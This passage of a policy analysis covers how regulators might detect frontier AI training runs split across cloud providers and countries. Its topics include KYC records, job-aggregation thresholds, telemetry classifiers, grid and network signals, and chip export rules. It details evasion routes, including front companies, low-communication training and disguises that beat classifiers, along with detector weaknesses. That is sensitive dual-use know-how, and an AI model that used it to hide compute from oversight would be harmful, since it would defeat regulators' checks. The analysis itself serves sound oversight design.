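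Alternatively, the customer could keep the count, as companies receiving chips had to under a license exception that JD Supra, a legal news site, described in 2025. The recipient had to tell the bureau when it reached the maximum TPP allowed for the year, and shipments totaling 3.2 million TPP or more (about 200 H100s) required advance notice. A similar rule for rented chips could require customers to state their total use across all providers before signing a contract. A customer could lie, but honest providers would have a document to rely on, and the authorities could punish the false statement without proving that the sites were linked.

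The workload test most closely measures what a safety regulator cares about, which is how much computing power goes into one model. It would ignore a university's 20 small projects but count a single run spread across four companies' chips. It is also the most intrusive test, because providers would have to examine customers' work closely enough to tell whether jobs in different data centers update the same model. Even close monitoring might find little evidence of a low-communication run, because its sites synchronize so rarely. The bureau's linked-data-center test is a partial version of the workload test that depends on whether facilities operate together. An operator can determine this from its own network plans, but a customer can make facilities work together without the operator's help.

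There is little evidence on what any of these tests would cost. Morrison Foerster expects companies to review their customer checks, compliance procedures, supply chains and contracts, but gives no estimate. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the November rule. That figure measures lost sales, not compliance costs, and the rule was presumably meant to stop some of that business. It also does not isolate the effect of adding up linked sites, because the same rule introduced license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies that depends on reporting.

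The customer test seems the best fit for export controls, because they aim to limit how much computing power a company can use, whatever the purpose. The test would have less effect if Chinese companies could get enough chips of their own. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have already reached China, and a limit on renting does not apply to those. For rules about powerful models, the owner test could be an easy first screen for companies with many sites. Regulators could then use the workload test only where they already have grounds for suspicion.

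## Linking jobs across customers, cloud providers and countries

A customer test or a workload test works only if somebody can compare records from different cloud providers. The usual proposal is for providers to keep similar records and pass some to a body that can match them.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

The idea goes back to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which compares cloud providers to banks and airlines. Governments already require banks and airlines to check who their customers are, keep records and sometimes refuse service. The paper proposes four similar roles for cloud providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers tell regulators, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

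Cloud providers already hold much of the data needed to link jobs. They store customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. For billing, they log which hardware each customer rents and for how long, and for maintenance they monitor power use and traffic between servers. Some also measure how busy each chip is. Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data. The billing records are hard for a customer to falsify and are enough to put an upper limit on the compute used. But to tell that accounts with two providers belong to the same developer, a regulator needs names and addresses, which are much easier to fake.

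Heim and colleagues consider it fairly easy for one company to spot a training run spread over its own data centers. For runs that cross companies, they suggest a technical system for exchanging information privately, and warn that sharing details of clients' runs could raise antitrust and confidentiality problems. To limit the intrusion, they suggest that a provider might report to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. That would protect privacy but make split runs harder to detect, because each provider may see nothing suspicious in its own part of the run.

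### What happened to the US rule on cloud customers

The US government tried to make part of this compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed know-your-customer rules for US cloud providers. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers using American servers. Executive Order 14110 later added a duty to report foreign customers who train very large models.

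AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the proposed rule. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a cloud provider would have had to collect the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and the places from which the customer would use the service. It would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used, and their foreign resellers would have had to run the same checks.

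Even if the rule had taken effect, it would have been a weak tool for finding split runs. It exempted accounts whose customers and beneficial owners were all American. It also barred providers from sharing the records with third parties unless the rule or another law allowed it. Providers could share "threat information" with other US providers, but it is unclear whether a suspected split run would have counted.

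Critics had other objections to the proposal. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers but argued that the measures would be ineffective. Heim and colleagues mention complaints about privacy and the competitiveness of US providers. The identity checks covered every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server. Heim and colleagues would check both foreign and American customers, but only those using enough compute for frontier models. For AI policy that seems the better design, because it requires far fewer checks and does not exempt most of the leading developers.

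The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024), lists no later step, and AGORA still classes the rule as proposed. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training.

Export controls have since introduced narrower disclosure requirements. The January 2026 rule on chip exports to China lets exporters seek case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial. To qualify, they must name the intended remote users from eight places, including China and Russia, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). All these lists go to one agency, which could in principle notice the same customer at several data centers. But the lists cover only certain chips and only the users that the applicant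 expects when applying.

US providers may also be breaking the law if they volunteer information. The law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries. The bill would not cover developers with no such association. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which targets remote access to restricted technology, International Business Times reported in November in *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026).

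### A procedure for adding up jobs

Seferis and Fist turn the record-keeping idea into a step-by-step procedure. Fist also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, so the two papers are not independent support for each other. The procedure rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can run the training of a frontier model.
2. Providers can measure a job's hardware, duration, network traffic and similar properties without looking at the customer's code or data.
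3. Providers can verify who their customers are.
4. Providers report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body, possibly under coded identifiers instead of names.
5. Developers want to finish training a new model within about 18 months. Forcing an evader to take three years or more would be good enough, because the field would have moved on by then.

The provider first records as training any job that the customer declares to be training. It compares every other job with fixed limits on total operations, throughput (operations per second) and the bandwidth between servers. A job that reaches all three limits counts as training, and one that reaches one or two counts as potentially training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP at this stage, so that the provider still detects parts of a split run. They accept more false alarms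 in order to miss fewer runs. They also argue that a developer can disguise training only by adding activity, such as fake work run alongside it, because the developer cannot reduce the compute that training needs.

The next stage examines all of one customer's jobs that might be training. The procedure adds up jobs that run one after another. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time, but only if they exchange more than a set amount of data. It then tries combinations of sequential and parallel jobs. If a total reaches the legal threshold, or the throughput reaches its limit, the procedure marks the customer for inspection.

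The throughput limit follows from the fifth assumption. If nobody should be able to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three years, the limit is

$$R = \frac{10^{26}}{3 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7}} \approx 1.06 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP per second}$$

or about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilization. This limit does most of the work against sequential splitting. Handing a half-trained model from one account to the next does not make training any faster, so a developer who stays below the limit needs three years no matter how many accounts it uses. Each provider can check throughput from its own records.

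Parallel jobs are harder because their throughputs add up. Suppose a developer trains a single model for 400 days on 2,500 H100s rented from each of three providers, at 40% utilization.

| | Limit | Each provider's job | Three jobs together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP | 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.03 × 10²⁶ |
| FLOP per second | 1.06 × 10¹⁸ | 9.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.97 × 10¹⁸ |
| Outcome | | Potentially training, no inspection | Inspection, if the procedure links the jobs |

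Whether the jobs are linked depends on how much data the three sites exchange. Seferis and Fist would set the limit by multiplying the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lowering the result by a few orders of magnitude. For example, a model with 400 billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 800 gigabytes. If training takes a million updates, exchanging the whole model at every update would move 800 petabytes, and dividing by 1,000 gives a limit of 800 terabytes. With a low-communication method that synchronizes every 500 updates, each site would send 800 gigabytes about every five hours, for a total of 1.6 petabytes. That is twice the limit, so the procedure would add up the three jobs and mark the developer for inspection.

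However, synchronizing half as often would bring the traffic down to the limit. A regulator could divide by 10,000 instead, which would set the limit at 80 terabytes. But the training text for a model like this one takes up roughly 170 terabytes, so a company that only copied its dataset from one cloud to another would also exceed the limit.

### The assumptions most at risk

Seferis and Fist did not test the procedure on real jobs. They reason it would work if their assumptions hold, and they acknowledge the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers with 95% accuracy on a research cluster, but those classifiers sort jobs by type and do not link them.

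The assumption that there are few capable providers looks weakest for split runs, where it matters most. Perhaps fewer than ten companies can host a whole frontier run, but many more can host one part of a split run, which in the example takes 2,500 H100s. If some of them don't report, the procedure cannot find the total.

Heim and colleagues partly answer this by noting that a new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much training compute as the last one. If the legal threshold is just above today's models, a developer of next-generation models would have to split the work among more than ten providers, each able to supply almost a full threshold's worth of compute. It would be hard to find that many providers, and harder to use them all without being noticed. This argument is persuasive for a developer at the frontier, but one who would settle for twice the threshold needs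 only three providers.

Better training methods make the problem worse. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by about two-thirds each year, and they expect regulators to adjust the limits. After two years, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would achieve what 10²⁶ does now, and the throughput limit would drop from about 2,700 H100s to 300. Many more customers rent 300 chips, so there would be many more alarms. As written, the throughput test would flag a customer that exceeded the limit for a single afternoon. The procedure also adds up sequential jobs without evidence that they are related, so a laboratory that ran a year of unrelated simulations could end up on the inspection list. Seferis and Fist think such errors are tolerable because only a few companies can afford frontier training, but that reason no longer holds when the limit is 300 chips.

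Many leading developers own their data centers or have close partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues point out that in these cases the developer and the cloud provider both profit from rapid progress, which gives them an incentive to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny, including inspections and protection for whistleblowers. Volunteer networks that run on people's own machines have no cloud provider to make a report.

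Reports are useful only if the identities in them match. The procedure checks one customer identifier at a time, so if the developer in the example rented through three front companies, it would be treated as three customers and each would be cleared. Coded identifiers don't help unless every provider derives the code from the same verified owner, and ownership is hard to define. Under the 25% test in the US proposal, a company with five equal owners has nobody above the threshold, so the provider would have to work out who exercised substantial control. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the enhanced checks that banks use for risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on the real owners. That would be affordable for a few dozen very large customers, but probably not for thousands.

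A central body could instead match jobs by their network traffic, whoever the customers are. This would catch the three front companies, but the body would need network records from every large customer, most of whom have done nothing wrong. These records also reveal more than a bill for chip-hours, because they show who sends data to whom. If the data pass through an intermediary, each provider would see only its own customer's connection to it.

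Seferis and Fist give three reasons to expect the exchange of data to stand out. A frontier run would move a great deal of data even after a thousandfold reduction, the transfers would come at regular intervals, and an ordinary training run has no need to exchange data with the outside world. The third reason is weaker than it was in 2024, when the low-communication experiments they cite had reached only about a billion parameters. Companies now openly link distant sites for training, and reinforcement learning can also span several sites.

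Seferis and Fist say the procedure fails outright for parallel jobs that exchange almost no data, such as expert models trained separately and joined only at the end. These jobs would stay below any workable data limit, so the procedure would never add them together. Developers have tried this only well below frontier scale, they note. Such training would be even harder to detect if a hundred small jobs could replace ten larger ones. They recommend that governments follow the research closely and think chips that report their own workloads might become necessary.

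The customer test would cover part of this gap because it adds up everything a customer rents, whether or not the jobs communicate. It would flag separately trained experts if they were all in one customer's name. But it would also flag every large customer with several unrelated projects, so a flag would work better as a reason to ask questions than as proof of a violation.

### When each country sees a lawful fragment

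Now suppose the three providers are in three countries, each with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Each national regulator sees a job at a third of the threshold, which breaks no local rule. Nobody has a reason to open an investigation, and most arrangements for international cooperation begin with one.

To find the run, the authorities would have to combine several kinds of record.

| Record | Who has it | What it could establish | Main obstacle |
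|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and ultimate owner | Cloud providers, company registers | The three tenants are the same developer | Data protection law, front companies |
| Number of chips, start and end dates | Cloud providers | The jobs overlap and together exceed the threshold | Trade secrets |
| Time and volume of outside traffic | Cloud providers | The sites were exchanging updates | Trade secrets, cost of keeping detailed logs |
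| Sales and transfers of chips | Chip sellers, customs and export authorities | A data center exists that has sent no reports | Rivalry between governments |

Data protection is the most familiar obstacle. The EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Heim and colleagues expect similar trouble if the United States makes providers report on foreign customers. But European data protection law covers individuals, so it would apply to the names of a company's owners and account holders and much less to the number of chips the company rented. The authorities could therefore exchange job sizes and dates first and ask for names only after finding a suspicious overlap.

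Trade secrets are harder to separate out, because a competitor can infer from the size and timing of a training run when a new model is coming and roughly how large it will be. Governments might also misuse the information. Heim and colleagues point to China's 2017 intelligence law, which requires companies to assist state intelligence work, and to orders under a US foreign surveillance law, which covered more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022. A government that expected its rivals to exploit the reports would have reason to withhold its own.

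The US CLOUD Act of 2018 already provides for agreements that let investigators in one country request data directly from companies in the other. Daskal, a lawyer writing for the national security site Lawfare, reports that the agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia are in force and that negotiations with the EU and Canada have stalled. Britain used its agreement to support an order that would have made Apple decrypt data, which may make other countries more cautious. The agreements are for investigating serious crimes, so they are poorly suited to routine reports about customers who, as far as any one country can tell, have complied with the law.

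Heim and colleagues propose an arrangement that would suit the three-country example better. A provider would report a foreign customer to the government of the customer's home country, if that country is an ally, and that government would exchange some information with the provider's own. All three reports on the developer would then reach the same office, which could add them up without an international database. The arrangement works only if the home government wants this information, and Heim and colleagues worry that some countries will offer light oversight to attract investment, much as Ireland has done with low corporate taxes. A developer could also evade the arrangement by using a front company in each of three countries, unless the authorities traced all of them to the same owner.

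Export controls give the United States some leverage over governments that don't cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its November 2026 rule on remote access that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include import restrictions and new license requirements for chips. Heim and colleagues go further with a "club approach," under which only countries that adopted common oversight standards could buy the most advanced chips. This could bring in governments that see little risk from AI. But it could also damage the US chip industry, and it would work only as long as the United States and its partners led in making the chips. The November rule targets Chinese companies' access to computing power, so the records it generates would not reveal a split training run by a developer from a friendly country.

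None of the broader forums has the job of matching customer records. The international network of AI safety institutes, which first met in November 2024, brings together government bodies that study and test models. It could agree on a common format for reports or study what a split run looks like from outside, though China is not a member. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement of 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its planned subjects are human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosing incidents would not by itself expose a split run, because a run that goes to plan causes no incident. The independent checks could be more useful if they covered cloud providers' records as well as developers' models.

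### How far the comparison with money laundering goes

Banks have dealt for decades with the similar problem of customers who split transactions to avoid detection. In the United States, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and deliberately splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. Banks also report transactions of any size that look suspicious. In most countries these reports go to a national financial intelligence unit, which can pass information to its counterparts abroad. More than 170 such units belong to the Egmont Group, which runs a secure network for these exchanges. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and publicly lists countries that fall short. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar body for compute.

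Compute should be easier to monitor than money in one respect. Financial intelligence units receive millions of reports, while only a small number of customers rent thousands of advanced chips. A central office could examine each of these customers.

The comparison with financial rules fails in other respects. Two jobs by the same company add up to a larger model only if they train the same one, whereas deposits by the same person always add up to a larger sum. Splitting a cash deposit into many small ones is hard to explain innocently, but a developer may use several clouds because no single provider has enough chips available or because one is currently cheaper. Governments also broadly agree that terrorists and organized criminals should not move money freely, which supports financial rules, but they have no such agreement about who should be allowed to train a large model.

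Timing also matters more for compute than for money. Investigators can sometimes freeze or recover laundered money long after the transfer. But once training ends, the developer can copy the model's parameters anywhere, so finding the run a year later would help establish who was responsible but wouldn't undo anything. In the three-provider example, the authorities would have 400 days to match the records before training ended. With 10,000 chips at each provider, training would take only 100 days, but every job would be far above the throughput limit and each provider could report it independently.

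US law protects banks from being sued by customers over the suspicions they report, and this protection would be fairly easy to copy for cloud providers. The Cloud Security Act would give them similar protection, but only for customers linked to US adversaries. Extending it to any suspected compute structuring would let providers start reporting before governments reach any international agreement.

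## Recognizing training from chip and network measurements

The procedure Seferis and Fist propose for adding up jobs works only if each cloud provider can tell when a customer is training a model without declaring it. Providers can try to infer this from physical signs, such as how much power the chips draw and how full their memory is, without reading the customer's code. Researchers call this workload classification.

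### What training looks like from outside

A chip that answers users' questions only runs text forward through a model. Training adds a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). A developer can spread that energy use over a longer period but cannot avoid it.

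Training also produces a repeating pattern of power use. In each step, the chips draw a high and fairly steady amount of power during the two passes. Power then dips briefly during the optimizer update, when the chips adjust the parameters, because the update depends mostly on the speed of the memory. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update makes training stand out more than any other part of the step. Memory use typically climbs at the start, as the chip loads the model and the working data for training, and then levels off.

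When many chips train together, they all pause to exchange gradients, and power use falls across the whole cluster. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports regular drops on eight servers at once during the training of a 70-billion-parameter model. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the load in the largest clusters may fall by 80% to 95% within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes a shallower drop of about 30%, roughly once a second, which a power meter for the whole building could still detect.

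### What remains when sites rarely synchronize

Low-communication training removes only some of the signs of training from chip and network measurements. Between synchronizations, each group of chips still runs a backward pass and an optimizer update at every step.

| Sign | Where to measure it | With rare synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| Backward pass and optimizer update | Each chip | Remains |
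| Memory that fills and then levels off | Each chip | Remains |
| Power rhythm of about one cycle per second | Power meter for the site | Remains at large sites, probably faint at small ones |
| Power swings at several sites at once | Electricity grid | Mostly disappears |
| Constant heavy traffic between sites | Network | Shrinks to occasional bursts or a thin stream |

A site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm because many chips pause together, so the rhythm is weaker at smaller sites. On a single chip, Kimpson and colleagues measured a swing of only about 0.4% of its power draw. Their detector follows the rhythm even when it speeds up or slows down. In simulations of a large facility, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Two meter readings a second are enough. But nobody has tried the method on a real facility,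 and the simulations do not cover sites with a handful of servers.

Swings at several sites at once would be more useful to a regulator, because they could show that the sites share a job. Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, compute an index of how closely power use moves together, from readings that grid operators already collect every second. If N sites have equally variable loads and every pair has the correlation ρ, the index is

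$$SI = \frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}$$

For three sites, the measure is one-third when their loads are unrelated and 1 when they move perfectly together. The method worked on a simulated grid with three AI data centers that synchronized constantly. But it compares the sites over 30-second windows, and the contributors to INTELLECT-1 synchronized only about once every 38 minutes. Even if they all paused together, only about one window in 76 would contain the pause. If training uses a streaming method, the chips don't need to pause at all.

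### Nine readings a second

The signs on each chip survive best, and Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a provider could recognize training from them. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements that Nvidia chips already produce: how busy the processor and the memory are, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the host computer. They did this during 1,404 runs of 162 workloads, on nine chip models from a laptop card to the B200, a data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference (running a finished model), and 185 were other work such as simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

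The classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. The version meant for deployment first classifies a job as AI work or not, then as training or not. It relies heavily on how the readings change over time, because a single snapshot would not be enough. In a separate test on one chip model, 101 of 286 non-training setups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training.

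On 30-second recordings, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work (its false-positive rate). It did almost as well on five-second recordings. The provider can make the classifier stricter or more lenient without retraining it. A stricter setting misses less training but raises more false alarms.

The classifier works on unfamiliar chips if its training data are varied. When Rahman and Tajdari left out each chip model in turn and trained on the other eight, accuracy on the missing one stayed above 99%. Training on a single chip model was less reliable. Accuracy was above 90% when the classifier was trained on one data center chip and tested on another, but often below 50%, worse than chance, when it was trained on a consumer chip and tested on a data center chip. A regulator can avoid this problem by collecting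 data from many kinds of chip.

All these experiments ran on single machines with at most eight chips, so none involved training across sites. The results should carry over to low-communication runs, because each chip does the same work between synchronizations, but this still needs testing. Real data centers also run a wider range of jobs, such as chatbots serving many users at once, which could raise the false-positive rate.

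### Disguises, and opponents who know the detector

Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining it after each round. When trained only on undisguised workloads, the classifier missed many disguises, including every run of one family. Once the training data included a disguise, the classifier detected it every time.

Performance on unfamiliar disguises matters more to a regulator. When the researchers left one family at a time out of the training data, the classifier caught an average of 95.2% of runs, or 92.2% including disguises designed with knowledge of its internals. It caught less than 90% of runs in five of the 20 families. The weakest result, 43%, was for a light form of fine-tuning disguised with such inside knowledge. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training runs that used several chips at once, which is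 encouraging because pretraining a large model takes many chips.

Researchers differ on how much an opponent will know about the detector. Rahman and Tajdari call inside knowledge of the classifier a disaster scenario, equivalent to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing it. Kimpson and colleagues assume from the start that the operator knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications. Rahman and Tajdari's view is reasonable for a cloud provider checking its own customers, since the provider can keep its classifier secret and update it often. But rival states would not accept accusations from a detector they could not inspect. Planning for an agreement between them should therefore rely on the classifier's averages of 43% and 87% on the two families designed with inside knowledge, rather than the headline 98%. The parties could still keep the timing of the measurements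 secret.

Disguises also slow training. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tested cut its speed by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time. These losses add to those from splitting the run. The strongest disguise against the power-meter method escaped detection in 13% of simulated runs after a full day, but in a small experiment it needed 93% more compute to train an equally good model. The added expense would deter most companies, but perhaps not a government or a wealthy developer.

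All of this assumes the readings are genuine. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that software with full control of the host computer can forge or suppress them. An owner has that control, while a customer who only rents chips usually can't change the provider's telemetry. Telemetry is therefore most useful when the provider is honest and the customer is the suspect. To monitor owners, regulators would need tamper-resistant chips or their own sensors.

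### Thirty-one false flags for every true one

Undeclared training is probably rare, so even a false-positive rate of 3.06% would likely produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a provider screens 100,000 jobs that customers have not declared as training, and one in 1,000 is training. The provider would wrongly flag about 3,057 jobs and correctly flag at most 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
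|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Other work | 3,057 | 96,843 | 99,900 |

There are about 31 false flags for every true one, and the chance that a flagged job really is training is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.989}{0.001 \times 0.989 + 0.999 \times 0.0306} \approx 3.1\%$$

In the experiments, 97.4% of flags were correct, but most of the runs were training. If training made up a smaller share of jobs, a smaller share of flags would be correct, even if the classifier were equally good at telling training from other work.

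Security researchers have known about this problem since 2000, when Stefan Axelsson showed that detecting rare intrusions into computer networks requires very low false-alarm rates. The provider in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to get one false flag per true one. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that intrusion detectors that look for unusual behavior rarely achieve a rate that low.

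The ratio matters less if the provider screens only large jobs. Among 1,000 such jobs with one violator, the classifier would still produce about 31 false flags, but a small team could examine them all. This is another reason to check a job's size first, as Seferis and Fist do. Checking size first would help less if the size limit had to be low enough to include every 16-chip job.

Watching for longer also helps if the provider combines the results sensibly. A month-long job contains more than 86,000 half-minute recordings, so almost every job would eventually be falsely flagged if one positive result were enough. Kimpson and colleagues instead combine the evidence from successive five-minute recordings and raise an alarm only when the total would be very unlikely at a facility without a large hidden run. In 2,000 simulated days without such a run, this produced three false alarms, or 0.15%.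 But repetition only removes random errors. Another kind of job with a regular cycle that resembles training will look suspicious every time.

### What a second stage would check

A second check could remove most of the remaining false flags. If it caught 95% of hidden training and wrongly flagged 1% of other work, it would cut the 3,057 false flags to about 31 and keep 94 of the 99 true ones, so about three-quarters of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, so the second should use different evidence from the first.

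One option is to check whether a chip's activity matches its declared work, instead of looking for training in general. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single H200 chip, recorded what permitted work looked like and then looked for departures from it. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among other work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is manageable for a suspect chip but not for routine monitoring, where 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day.

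This check also needs a trustworthy reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake. A reference that already contained training was more dangerous, because the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Inspectors would have to be sure what the chip was running during the recording.

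Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest letting an inspector temporarily read the code of a suspicious workload. They also suggest rerunning part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, to see whether the results match. Either check would give stronger evidence than reanalyzing the same telemetry, but both expose code that companies and governments guard closely. A provider could start by asking the customer for an explanation and reserve these checks for the few cases that remain suspicious.

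Inspectors could also check whether the declared work accounts for so much of the chips' capacity that too little time was left for a prohibited run. Power measurements alone are weak evidence for this, because the energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimate that in the worst case, a power record cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a machine's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. In an actual test, they hid at least 41%. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which include rerunning the declared work, the upper limit on hidden work fell to about 6%.

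### Privacy and running costs

Collecting telemetry takes little computing time and reveals little. Rahman and Tajdari found no measurable slowdown from reading the nine signals, but report that a method using detailed performance counters adds 1,200% to 5,300% to a job's running time. Their signals exclude the model's parameters, training data and code, but do show when a customer is training and for how long. Competitors would like to know this, so providers would still need to limit who sees the results.

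External sensors cost more and raise greater privacy concerns. Someone has to install them and protect them from tampering, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect the regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site. Their sensor distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, but researchers have used similar physical measurements to work out a model's structure. Slower sampling might reduce that risk, and when Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

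### Training, or part of a larger run

Even when accurate, these methods don't show whether a chip is part of a larger run. Training on 16 chips is lawful almost everywhere, and universities and small companies do it routinely. If four providers each find a customer training on 500 chips, the chips could be training four separate modest models or one large model together, and they would look much the same in either case.

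Some clues could connect the sites. Copies of one model should fill about the same amount of memory and may start and stop at similar times. But many unrelated developers fine-tune the same open models on the same chips, so such matches would be common. Stronger evidence would come from the exchange of updates between sites, or from customer records, which a central body could compare across providers. Rahman warns that a regulator who finds one site may still be unable to prove that it is part of a distributed run. A classifier would mainly help here by shortening the list of jobs to compare.

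Classification also requires someone to monitor the chips. If a developer owns its 250 small sites, there is no cloud provider to read the telemetry, and a regulator cannot attach sensors at sites it doesn't know about. The electricity supplier and the internet provider are the outside companies most likely to notice anything.

### What internet providers can observe

Most internet traffic is encrypted, so an internet provider can measure how much data a site exchanges, when, and with which addresses, but can't read the updates. The amount of traffic may not be unusual either. The small sites in Rahman's simulations can jointly exceed the EU's threshold with less than 40 megabits per second of traffic each, while the average US household connection can download at 310 megabits per second and upload at 57.

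That comparison makes evasion look somewhat easier than it is, because it uses what a connection can carry rather than what people typically use. A site that exchanged 40 megabits per second all month would move about 13 terabytes, which might well stand out on a home connection. It would stand out less at a business that backs up files or hosts video. The developer can also vary the timing of the traffic and hide its destination without slowing the training. Rahman calls for more research but thinks evaders have the advantage.

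In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets were enough to distinguish between types of model trained this way. An investigator might use this technique to check whether two suspected sites are training similar models. However, the experiments took place on a controlled test network, where nobody was trying to disguise the traffic. An eavesdropper could also use the technique to learn about lawful projects.

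Searching all internet traffic for split runs would bring back the base-rate problem on a larger scale. With 10 million connections and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an internet provider would flag about 10,000 innocent customers. Traffic records would be more useful for following up a specific suspicion, for example by showing whether a site named by an informant regularly exchanges data with other sites.

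## Export controls on link speed and on gaming chips

Export controls act earlier than monitoring because they limit which chips a developer can buy. The US Commerce Department has tried to restrict chips suited to training large models while exempting gaming cards. For a year, one of its criteria was how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips. Low-communication training makes link speed a weaker test and may also make the exempt gaming cards more useful to developers.

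### From link speed to performance density

In October 2022, the department began to require a license for sending China any chip that had a computing speed of at least 4,800 on the measure now called TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The company then sold Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second, and later the H800, a version of the H100 with the same link speed. The rule exempted any chip with links below the threshold, however fast it computed, so Nvidia could sell the H800 without a license even though it could do three times as much arithmetic as the A100.

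The Bureau of Industry and Security decided that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSET, a Georgetown University research center on technology and security. In October 2023 the agency dropped the link-speed condition and put two measures in its place:

$$\text{TPP} = \max_b \,(b \times R_b) \qquad\qquad \text{PD} = \frac{\text{TPP}}{A}$$

Here R_b is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second on b-bit numbers, A is the area in square millimeters of its logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), and PD is performance density. A excludes memory stacks and older types of transistor. For the A800, TPP is 16 × 312 = 4,992, and dividing by 826 square millimeters gives a PD of about 6.0.

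A data center chip needs a full license for China if its TPP is at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. For some chips below these thresholds, the exporter only has to notify the government in advance. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the change was meant to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. Lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 for every chip would also have done this, but CSET points out that it would have restricted discontinued data center chips and ordinary gaming cards too. Density separates new chips from old ones because newer manufacturing fits more processing power into the same area.

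The table applies both versions of the rule to exports to China, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Fastest link (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
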